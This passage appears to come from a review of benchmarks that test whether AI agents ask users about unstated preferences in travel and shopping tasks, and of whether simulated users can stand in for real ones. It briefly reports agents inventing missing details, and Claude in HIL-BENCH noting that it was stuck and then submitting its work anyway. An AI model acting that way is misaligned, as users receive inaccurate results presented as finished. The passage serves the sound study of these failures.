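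The agents satisfied most withheld preferences but didn't necessarily discover them. In the shop, DeepSeek sent the user no messages in at least half of its completed runs, yet it satisfied 71% of withheld preferences. This is probably because many suitable products had the right features anyway, or because the opening request made the preferences easy to guess. The score depends only on the purchase, so a lucky choice scores the same as one based on a good inference.

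Conversation seems to have mattered more in travel. Claude and DeepSeek sent the user between four and five messages per trip and satisfied almost nine in ten withheld preferences. The two GPT models sent about two messages and satisfied around seven in ten. Llama was an exception, as it sent almost four messages but had the lowest score.

Agents score far lower on triggered preferences in the shop than in travel, and differences between the tests probably account for much of this. In travel, the agent chooses from about 14 options for each booking, and only one satisfies every preference. If it finds that option by asking about other things, it satisfies the triggered preference without mentioning the relevant feature. This is much less likely in the shop, which has a million products. The shop scenarios also contain only about 35 triggered preferences, so the differences between models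 there are uncertain.

It's also debatable whether missing a triggered preference should count as a failure. A runner who never hears about carbon-fibre plates may be happy with the shoes. *ACCORD* deducts points anyway, whereas the COSHOP shoppers judge a recommendation only by preferences they have formed. The *ACCORD* score is best read as a measure of missed opportunities, which matter to users even when they go unnoticed.

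No model achieved a perfect outcome in as many as 30% of the scenarios. Perfect outcomes are much harder to achieve when there are more preferences to satisfy, and purchases average about five while trips average 11. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of satisfying each preference, it would satisfy all five in 59% of purchases but all 11 in only 31% of trips. Claude's average score was higher for travel than for shopping (0.81 against 0.76), but it had fewer perfect outcomes in travel.

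### Telling agents to consider their uncertainty

*ACCORD* also tested a prompt that made the agent state, before every action, whether it was still unsure about a preference that affected the decision. If so, it was supposed to talk to the user first.

The prompt made the weaker models ask too many questions. Llama used up its turns and finished 23% of its trips, down from 96%, and DeepSeek finished 57%, down from 100%. For Claude and the two GPT models, the overall score in each domain changed by less than 0.03.

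The prompt changed Claude's behaviour in travel, although the paper concludes that it generally didn't change the agents' behaviour. Claude sent 7.5 messages per trip instead of 4.5, yet its score on withheld preferences stayed at 0.88 and its overall score rose only from 0.81 to 0.82. The extra messages must have been about things that made little difference to the bookings, or Claude failed to use the answers.

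Among the Claude and GPT models, the largest improvement on triggered preferences was GPT-5.1's in the shop, from 0.18 to 0.30. The scenarios contain about 35 such preferences, so this is a gain of roughly four preferences. The prompt instructs agents to look for uncertainty about what the user wants, which is of limited help when the user has no view yet and the agent needs to bring up a feature.

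### Requests from a travel platform

The users in *UserBench* and *ACCORD* have invented preferences. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from real requests on Amap, Alibaba's map service. Its test, TravelBench, has 500 requests that an agent can handle alone, 500 that call for a conversation and 100 that it cannot fulfil. In the conversations, a language model plays the user from a profile that the agent can't see. The profile combines real users' anonymized preferences with invented details such as family structure.

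The researchers sorted the requests by running two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, three times each on every request. If the models asked the user something in all six runs, the request went into the conversation set. If they asked nothing in at least four, it went into the set for agents working alone. Human reviewers agreed with at least 95% of the labels they checked. But this procedure leaves out requests on which the models asked in three to five runs, and testing agents on those could reveal the most about how well they judge when to ask.

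TravelBench doesn't check whether the final plan satisfies each preference in the profile. Another language model rates the run from 1 to 5 on planning, use of information, presentation and, in conversations, the quality of the questions. If $\bar r$ is the average rating, the score is

$$S = \frac{\bar r - 1}{4} \times w \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{faulty tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}}\right)$$

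where $w$ is a correction that lowers about 3% of the scores because the first rating was too generous. A run with an average rating of 4 and one faulty call in ten scores $0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.675$, or 67.5 on the 100-point scale. The judge's ratings differed from those of human reviewers by 0.52 points on average, while the reviewers differed from one another by 0.48.

| Model | Conversations | Working alone | Requests it cannot fulfil | Average of the three |
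|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 62.6 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Kimi-K2-0925 | 50.0 | 61.6 | 94.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 76.9 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 70.9 | 35.0 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 did well on complete requests, but its score fell by more than half when it had to talk with the user. The same judge rated both sets with similar criteria, so this is good evidence that planning a trip and conducting the conversation are separate abilities.

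The ranking in the last column depends on how the researchers weighted the scores. They gave the set of 100 impossible requests the same weight as each set of 500. If every request counted equally, DeepSeek-V3.2 would rank first with about 80 points, ahead of Qwen-Plus with 74.

An agent passes an impossible request if its first reply contains a marker that means it can't do the task. The instructions for this set mention the marker, so an agent that gives up easily has an advantage. "Impossible" also covers requests that lack necessary context, such as a starting point. A deployed agent should usually ask for that information, but the agents in this set can't talk to the user. Kimi's score of 94 therefore doesn't show that it would handle the same requests well in ordinary use.

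### Shopping for televisions and laptops

Visa (2026), which sells payment services for AI agents, published the most recent of these tests on 5 November. It tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping scenarios, three times each, for 990 runs in total. In one scenario, a customer shopping for a television mentions a relative's favourite brand and a membership with a supplier, but leaves out the budget and several technical needs. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the simulated shoppers' needs included a 30-day return window and compatibility with a child's games console.

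A run passes only if the agent discovers every requirement in the scenario and then makes the right decision, which is sometimes to buy nothing. Visa included the discovery rule so that an agent can't pass with a lucky guess. *RealWorldShop* (2026) similarly instructs its agents to recommend a product only when the user's current wishes and the catalogue support it.

The agents passed 57.2% of the runs. Agents based on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse did best, at 82%, followed by a Claude agent at 76%. An OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%, and the weakest model passed 29%. Each model had 45 runs, so the difference between Claude and OpenAI is about five runs and could easily be chance, unlike the 24-run difference between the best and worst models. *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese report published a week later, gave the same best and worst scores but an overall pass rate of 56.6%,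 or about six fewer passing runs.

The agents passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34% of the time. If every model had the same chance of passing every scenario, that figure would be 19%, and if repeated attempts always gave the same result, it would be 57%. Some combinations of model and scenario were therefore reliably easier than others, but many results changed between attempts, so an agent that succeeds once may fail the same task the next time.

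Visa also reports that the five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70% of their runs, while the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44%. This gap doesn't show how much asking better questions improves purchases, because a run fails if the agent misses a requirement, even if it buys the right item.

In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the agent bought a product. Some of these agents bought an unsuitable product. Others failed to discover a requirement but may still have bought a suitable one. Visa doesn't report how many purchases were of each kind. The difference matters because a shopper would want to return an unsuitable television but might never notice that the agent had guessed correctly.

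The test covers only choosing a product, though Visa plans to add payment and checkout later. Its 42.8% failure rate therefore reflects problems with learning the shopper's needs, searching for products and deciding whether to buy. Visa's announcement doesn't separate these causes. An agent on a real shopping site could also fail to complete the order, so its overall success rate might be lower.

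### Do the scores reflect the models or the tests?

The four tests apply quite different standards:

| Test | What earns the score | Could a lucky guess succeed? | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UserBench*, one choice | An option that meets every preference for one booking | Yes | 8% to 36% of bookings |
| *ACCORD*, travel, average score | The average degree to which the bookings satisfy the preferences | Yes | 0.58 to 0.81 |
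| *ACCORD*, travel, perfect outcomes | Bookings that satisfy every preference for the whole trip | Yes | 4% to 21% of trips |
| TravelBench, conversations | A judge's ratings of the questions, planning and answer | Partly, since the judge also rates the questions | 36 to 83 out of 100 |
| Visa | Every requirement discovered and the right decision about buying | No | 29% to 82% of runs |

The two *ACCORD* rows describe the same trips, planned by the same models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.81 by one measure and 21% by the other, so a gap of that size between two tests can come from the measures alone.

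*UserBench* and *ACCORD* tested different models, but each included a 70-billion-parameter Llama. On *UserBench*, Llama-3.3 made a correct choice for 21% of bookings. On *ACCORD*, the slightly older Llama-3.1 satisfied every preference on 4.3% of trips. If a trip has three bookings and each succeeds independently, that is equivalent to getting 35% of single bookings right. The same conversion gives 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 32% for Claude Sonnet 4 on *UserBench*. Since even an older Llama did better on *ACCORD*, a good part of Claude's apparent progress may come from differences between the tests. For instance, *ACCORD*'s travellers may answer questions more plainly than *UserBench*'s, who always reply with hints.

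Some differences between models carry over from one test to another. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 ranked in that order in both TravelBench's conversations and *ACCORD*'s travel scenarios, although one test relies on a judge and the other checks the bookings with fixed rules. DeepSeek's lead in travel is therefore probably real. In *ACCORD*'s shop, however, DeepSeek rarely spoke to the user and finished slightly behind GPT-5.1.

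Visa's agents had the highest all-or-nothing scores, even though they were scored by the strictest rule. They were probably newer than the models in the other tests, which date from 2025 or earlier. But the shoppers in Visa's test volunteered some of their needs, and may have had fewer needs than the travellers in *ACCORD*. Without results for the same model on both tests, it is unclear how much of the difference in scores comes from better models.

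None of the four tests includes results for agents that knew every preference from the start. COSHOP and Ask2Decide do, which helps to separate poor questioning from poor searching or planning. A similar run of Visa's scenarios would show whether the agents that bought the wrong television had misunderstood the customer or searched badly. All of these tests rely on simulated users, whose replies may differ from those of real customers.

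## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Nearly every score in the previous section comes from a conversation between two language models. Researchers use simulated users because recruiting people for every run is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. Visa's 990 runs would have required 990 conversations with real shoppers, and every new model would require another 45. Researchers also know exactly what a simulated user wants. But an agent's score depends partly on how the simulated user behaves.

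### How a simulator decides what to reveal

The simulated traveller in *UserBench* hints at preferences when the agent asks specific questions. GPT-4o sorts each message from the agent into one of four types before it replies. If the traveller has no preference on the point, or has already revealed it, the agent gets a stock reply saying so.

Each message can draw out only one preference. If an agent asks about bed size, breakfast and parking together, it gets a hint about one at most, whereas most people would answer all three. Qian and colleagues found that agents drew out no more than 31% of preferences with their own questions, and this limit is probably part of the reason.

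In ReSHAPE, a formula first determines whether the simulated user accepts a plan. Claude Haiku 4.5 then states the result in a sentence or two without seeing the user's hidden preferences, so it can't reveal them. The reply to an acceptable plan may mention a drawback only if that drawback outweighs all the others combined.

Other simulators rely on a prompt to control what they reveal, and they often reveal too much. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven language models play the customer in 375 customer-service tasks and told them to wait until the agent asked for information. One simulated customer gave a name and phone number in its first message. Such early disclosure was the most common fault, with 480 cases in about 2,600 conversations. The count is approximate because Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied the criteria.

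When the simulated customer volunteered information early, the agent's success rate changed by only about four points, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations. The success rate therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have asked for that information. The choice of simulator had a larger effect on success. GPT-5.5's average success rate ranged from 64% to 80% depending only on which model played the customer.

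### People who say only that a plan is wrong

Tang and colleagues had people play the operator in 22 of their Ask2Decide planning tasks. Nineteen participants completed 79 sessions and sent 321 replies to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the planning agent. The participants weren't experts in routing or staffing, so the app gave them the hidden facts and showed them whether each plan would work.

After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would fix it. The figure was 7% for an ordinary simulator, a language model given the facts and rules in a single prompt. For example, if a plan used a truck that had broken down that morning, a person might write "this won't work", while the simulator would usually mention the breakdown. The participants had no real deliveries to make, so a dispatcher with something at stake might be more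 forthcoming.

Real and simulated users differed less in their outcomes than in their replies. The agent's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 48% of runs with the ordinary simulator. Tang and colleagues report that the final plan failed slightly more often with people, and they attribute this to the withheld corrections. But their percentages for the final plan correspond to six failures in 79 sessions with people and four in 66 runs with the simulator, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

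### A simulator fitted to the replies

Tang and colleagues then built a calibrated simulator, CalOp, which produces each reply in three steps:

1. A program randomly chooses how to behave, at rates taken from nine of the participants. It decides whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, how long the reply should be, and how many facts it may contain.
2. A language model selects the facts that the agent's message literally asks about. If the agent names an object whose details have changed, the reply must state the change.
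3. The language model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

| | People | Ordinary simulator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Hidden facts per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Correcting fact withheld after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plan optimal | 82% | 83% | 77% |
| Average loss of final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

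Across 11 measures of its replies, CalOp differed from people by an average of 21%, compared with 40% for the ordinary simulator. The difference would probably be larger for new people, because the comparison includes replies from the nine participants who supplied the rates. CalOp also has no lasting personality, so it may withhold a fact in one turn and volunteer one in the next, whereas a reticent person would probably keep withholding facts.

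About 1% of CalOp's answers were wrong or invented. A scripted agent that asked about every hidden fact found the best plan in 21 of the 22 tasks. It missed the best plan in the other task because CalOp mentioned a football match but left out that the person couldn't attend.

CalOp's replies were more lifelike, but there is no clear evidence that it gives more accurate scores. The uncertainty ranges for the final plans overlap for people and both simulators, and the ordinary simulator came closer than CalOp to matching people on the share of optimal plans.

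Tang and colleagues also used 24 tasks to test how much the choice of simulator matters, running DeepSeek once in each condition. Its first plan was unworkable on 14 tasks with the ordinary simulator and 16 with CalOp. When DeepSeek received all the facts at the start, that number fell to one or two with either simulator. Both simulators answer only specific questions, so the agent has to work out what to ask. They differ more in how much they help after a wrong plan.

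The main finding, that missing information causes most of the failures, also held with people. Giving the agent all the facts cut the share of its first plans that were unworkable from 33% to 6% in the human study, and from 48% to 3% with the ordinary simulator on the same tasks. The simulator therefore seems to have overstated the size of the effect.

### Real people in a simulated shop

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real customers on τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria followed instructions such as to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. The agent was always GPT-4o.

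The researchers had first run the test five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. When American participants played the customer, it was 45%.

Success rates with simulated and real users are close on average but differ at individual levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 31% of the American participants. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with only 39%. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them, since an agent can fail a task five times in a row and still have some chance of success. The selection method doesn't explain why the gap differed between groups of people, since they all drew from the same 18 tasks.

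| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 51% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 44% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 44% | 17.6 |

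The simulator was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), though in the youngest age group it was equally inaccurate for Indian participants. The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English, and the gap grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 33% and 52%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The differences in success rate between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

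Simulated customers asked questions in 19% of their turns, compared with 10% for people, and used polite phrases about twice as often. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of those with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, who more often caused the failure themselves. Role-play may explain some of the failures people caused, because people buying something for themselves have no task sheet to misread. They can still misstate what they want, which a simulator that follows its instructions closely will rarely do.

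*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models, when simulating users, made the test easier than people did. In one task, a person returning an air purifier identified themselves with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, polite sentences and finished in three turns.

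Agents succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites similar results as evidence that realistic users expose weaknesses in agents. Zhou and colleagues think the success rates were lower because these models are bad at following a complicated role. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. A lower success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic, and *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) adds that even a simulator that closely resembles people can produce unrealistic success rates.

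Better prompts haven't reliably solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its average gap from the human success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues gave their simulator a name and a home city, which narrowed the gap by 7.9 points for Indian participants but widened it by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

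### Satisfaction and walking away

Language models also give conversations higher ratings than the people who took part in them. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations in Zhou and colleagues' study, it scored willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher than people did on a five-point scale. However, it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

Automatic checks of the final order don't measure satisfaction either. People considered a conversation successful in 71% of the cases where it failed τ-bench's check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the cases where it passed. Passing the check is therefore a poor guide to how customers feel. These opinions don't prove that the check was wrong, because a customer may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card.

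A τ-bench customer also can't abandon the purchase. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulators with real purchase records and found that the distortion was concentrated among people who didn't buy. If simulated customers always stay, a shopping agent isn't penalized for asking ten tedious questions that might drive a real customer away.

### Would people accept the same plans?

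Zhang and colleagues tested whether people would accept the plans that the ReSHAPE simulator accepts. Twenty students each read about six travellers and their priorities. For each traveller, they chose between a plan that met the original request and one that didn't. Half of the plans that didn't meet the request offered something the traveller valued instead, and the other half offered something the traveller didn't care about.

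Ten students judged each of the 12 scenarios. A majority agreed with the simulator in 11 scenarios, and the students split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulator's 76% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 85%. No simulator that gives one answer per scenario could have matched more of these choices, because the students disagreed among themselves and the simulator never went against a majority. But a single simulated user hides this disagreement. In two scenarios, four of the ten students rejected a trade-off that the simulator accepts.

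The students saw the traveller's priorities in writing and judged finished plans, so the study supports how the simulator weighs those priorities. It didn't test whether the simulator answers questions as people would, and the finding that showing plans works better than asking also depends on that. Saracay and colleagues' 25-person study of preference formation didn't compare simulated shoppers' replies with real ones either.

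### Which results hold up?

A comparison can be unfair even when every agent is tested with the same simulator. Suppose we want to compare a hotel agent that asks whether price or quiet matters more with one that never asks and uses only what the user volunteers. If the simulated user states the preference at the start, both agents book a hotel worth 90, so the test shows no difference between them. With a real user who waits to be asked, the first agent still books a hotel worth 90, but the second books hotel C, worth 70.

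To stand in for real users, a simulator has to react to differences between agents as people would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) points out that a simulator can match how often people object overall even if its objection rate stays the same when the assistant behaves differently.

Existing checks can miss such problems. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different group, planted ten kinds of fault in a simulator and tested four published methods for judging simulator quality. No method caught more than six, and all four missed a simulated user that favoured one agent. Such favouritism is a possible concern for *UserBench*, where GPT-4o played the traveller and was also the top-scoring agent in the main version. Fixed labels for correct bookings limit any favouritism, but a second simulator would be a useful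 check.

The most reliable results compare one agent under two conditions and find a large difference. The loss from missing information in Ask2Decide has the best support because it also appeared with people. COSHOP's fall from 94% to 28% probably reflects a real difficulty too, although its size depends on the rules for how shoppers form preferences. The advantage of showing plans in ReSHAPE appeared with two models, but only with one simulator and a narrow set of permitted questions. Large differences between models under one simulator, such as Visa's 82% against 29%, are probably also real, but a lead of a few points may not be.

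Absolute success rates with simulated users don't carry over to real ones. Changing only the simulator moved an agent's score by 9 points in Seshadri and colleagues' tests and by 15 in Jain and Sandhu's. There is also no standard correction to apply to Visa's 57% or *UserBench*'s 22%. Customer-service simulators tend to make the test too easy, but a simulated traveller who only hints, and reveals one preference at a time, may make it harder than real people would.

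Claims about satisfaction need ratings from real users, such as those from the 75 writers who tried *DiscoverLLM*. For other results, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that this group should include speakers of different dialects.

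## Why do agents act too early, and can training change that?

The airline agent that booked a flight without asking what "later" meant had the tools to find out and a customer ready to answer. Researchers have suggested that models make such mistakes because they may fill in missing details by default, their training may reward single replies instead of whole conversations, or they may fail to use information they already have. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

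### Filling in what the user left out

A booking tool won't run without a date, so an agent that hasn't been given one must either ask for it or make one up. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models ask for missing details or make them up. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied when agents should interrupt a purchasing manager.) Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 instructions for 100 online tools. Of the faulty instructions, 56% left out information that the tool required. The rest contained errors or ambiguous references, or asked for something the tools couldn't do.

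The researchers then introduced these faults into 200 clear instructions and gave the altered instructions to eight models. When information was missing, GPT-4o asked the expected question in 52% of tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 24% and DeepSeek-R1 in 10%. OpenAI's o3-mini never asked. A prompt that told the models to check for missing information before each tool call raised these rates to between 54% and 90%.

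Asking didn't always lead to a better result. With the new prompt, GPT-4o asked the right question in 90% of tasks but made the right tool calls in only 58%, up from 48%. Its final answers were right in 36%, up from 34%.

Wang and colleagues attribute early action to next-token prediction, the part of training in which a model learns to continue a text with likely words. On this account, a model given a booking request without a date fills in a plausible one because that is a likely continuation. But they didn't test this by training a model differently, and their results suggest that it can't be the whole explanation. All eight models learned by next-token prediction, yet how often they asked ranged from 0% to 74%, and changing the prompt raised o3-mini's rate from 0% to 78%.

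### Rewards for one reply at a time

Most chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes them more likely to give replies that people prefer. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that this training makes models passive because it usually judges each reply on its own, while the benefit of asking a question comes only later. In the hotel example, someone who judges only the next reply might give 70 points for booking hotel C and none for asking whether price or quiet matters more. Someone who also sees the next exchange might give the question 85 points, after subtracting some for the user's effort.

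In one of their examples, a user wants code to split a text file into words. One reply was code that also deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another was a set of questions for the user about the details. A language model that judged only helpfulness preferred the first reply, although its code was wrong. When the researchers also scored two or three simulated turns of the conversation that followed, the reply with questions scored much higher.

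They then trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to help edit documents. Some versions were rewarded based on the immediate reply alone, and others based on up to three turns ahead. The versions trained with the longer horizon generally produced better documents with less text for the user to read, even when both rewards measured the same things. This shows that a reward's time horizon can change how a model behaves. It doesn't show that commercial models act too early for this reason, since nobody retrained those models with a different horizon.

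Rewarding only the final result can also harm the conversation. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025; not the Sun and colleagues who studied unnecessary tool calls), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a model to find the functions that a vague bug report was about. Rewarding only correct answers raised the model's task score from 39 to 57, but the share of conversations in which it respected the user's preferred way of interacting fell from 69% to 57%. When the reward also covered those preferences and the quality of the model's questions, the task score was almost the same and the share of conversations respecting the preferences rose to 89%.

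### Knowing something and not using it

An agent can also choose an option that it estimates to be worse than another. Suppose the hotel agent books hotel B, with an expected utility of 60, instead of hotel C, with 70. It loses 10 points that it could have gained without learning anything new. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this loss the belief-action gap. Knowing the user's type would be worth another 20 points, but the gap doesn't include the value of missing information.

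Researchers measured the gap in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved around a grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Classifiers estimated the model's belief about its position from its internal activations, and a second method inferred the value it assigned to each position from its moves. On the scale of those values, the gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then moved into it.

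The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. When the reasoning also included an explicit decision, the preference had almost always settled before that point, usually by several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). The reasoning still affected the move, because inserting reasoning from a different decision changed the move to match the inserted reasoning.

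This grid task differs greatly from hotel booking because the model could see the whole grid and had no user to question. The inferred values also predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Okcu and colleagues say their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. The experiment makes it plausible that a booking agent could notice a missing preference and book anyway, but this is an inference.

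Settling early isn't always a mistake. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions ten times each. When the model's internal states at the fourth step were similar across runs, the runs tended to have similar lengths. Much of this link arose because the runs had retrieved the same documents. The states were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it mostly got right, so their similarity couldn't be used to tell whether the model had settled too soon.

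### Gaps that appear as the work proceeds

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about agents that can ask for help. Its 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks each have three to five gaps. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick".

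Many of these gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of the gaps. For example, a traveller's agent might learn only during the search that the cheap fare excludes luggage.

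The agent asks questions through a tool that answers only those targeting one of the gaps. Precision is the share of its questions that are relevant, recall is the share of gaps it resolves, and Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of the agent's three attempts passes.

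| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% |
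| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% |

The size of the drop depends partly on the study's design. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 62% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it will resolve all four in about 15% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 38%, the same as Claude's score on the database tasks. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions.

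The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, and mostly used the right tools with wrong values. Claude noticed more often, but in 45% of its failures classed as departures from the user's request, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. This looks like the belief-action gap in a more realistic setting, although a language model classified the failures and Claude's written reasoning may not reflect why it acts. Even so, a prompt that helps an agent notice missing information might help the GPT models more than Claude, which would need to act on what it notices.

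### How training with simulated users works

If the wrong reward contributes to premature action, a better one might reduce it. Most of the methods below follow the same basic procedure:

1. The researchers take a task with a known answer and remove details from the request. They give the full request to a simulated user.
2. The model attempts the task several times, and can question the simulated user each time.
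3. A program, sometimes with the help of a language model, scores each attempt.
4. The training algorithm makes the choices in attempts that scored above average more likely, and those in attempts that scored below average less likely.
5. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

SAGE-Agent's certainty-based reward scores the type of action at a single step, whereas these methods also use what the simulated user says next. They differ mainly in what they reward.

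CollabLLM scores a reply $m$ by simulating how the conversation might continue. If $h$ is the conversation so far and $f$ is a possible continuation, the reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[R^*(h, m, f)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the average over simulated continuations. The score $R^*$ adds the quality of the final result to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts up to one point for the amount of text. Simulating every conversation to its end would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues settled on two turns as a good compromise. Their training then favours the replies with higher estimated rewards.

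Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, the group that made *UserBench*, give the model credit during the conversation. If $r_j$ is the progress made at turn $j$, one version of the total is

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that early progress counts for more. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a correct booking worth one point earns 0.8 at the second turn and 0.33 at the sixth. The researchers also tried different ways of dividing credit among the turns. A useful question may earn nothing by itself, so a model that receives no credit for turns without immediate progress can learn to stop asking. The best version gave every turn equal credit and used the discounted total to compare conversations. An undiscounted total did worse.

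*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains a separate small model, the clarifier, which can question the user after the main agent's tool calls. Let $G$ be a written description of what the user really wants, $L$ its length in tokens, $x$ the conversation so far, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, q, a) - \log P(G \mid x)\right]$$

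The clarifier itself supplies the probabilities $P$. If the answer raises the typical probability of each token in the description from 0.50 to 0.60, the reward is $\log(0.60/0.50) = 0.18$. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting exchange can earn a negative reward. Like other measures of information, this reward can be positive for a question whose answer wouldn't change the booking.

Elfeki and colleagues also turned their benchmark into a reward for training. The model gets 0.3 for each relevant question, loses 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and receives a final reward equal to the share of gaps it found.

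### One reward worked by hand

Sun and colleagues add three rewards, which they call productivity, proactivity and personalization. Productivity is the task score, up to 1. For proactivity, the model earns 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to look something up. For personalization, it earns 0.05 if it interacts in the style the user prefers and can lose points if it doesn't. The algorithm treats any total above 1 as 1 and any total below 0 as 0.

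The researchers used this reward for programming and web research, but it is easy to apply to a hotel booking. Suppose a user asks for a room on Thursday and doesn't mention that quiet matters most, so hotel B is the right choice. The user wants short questions, and the agent complies in all four of these conversations:

| What the agent does | Task | Questions | Style | Total | After limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
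| Asks "Price or quiet?" and books B | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Also asks about pillows, hears "I don't know", and books B | 1 | −0.10 | +0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Asks "Price or quiet?", has the user look up B's distance from the station, and books B | 1 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Asks only about pillows and books A | 0 | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

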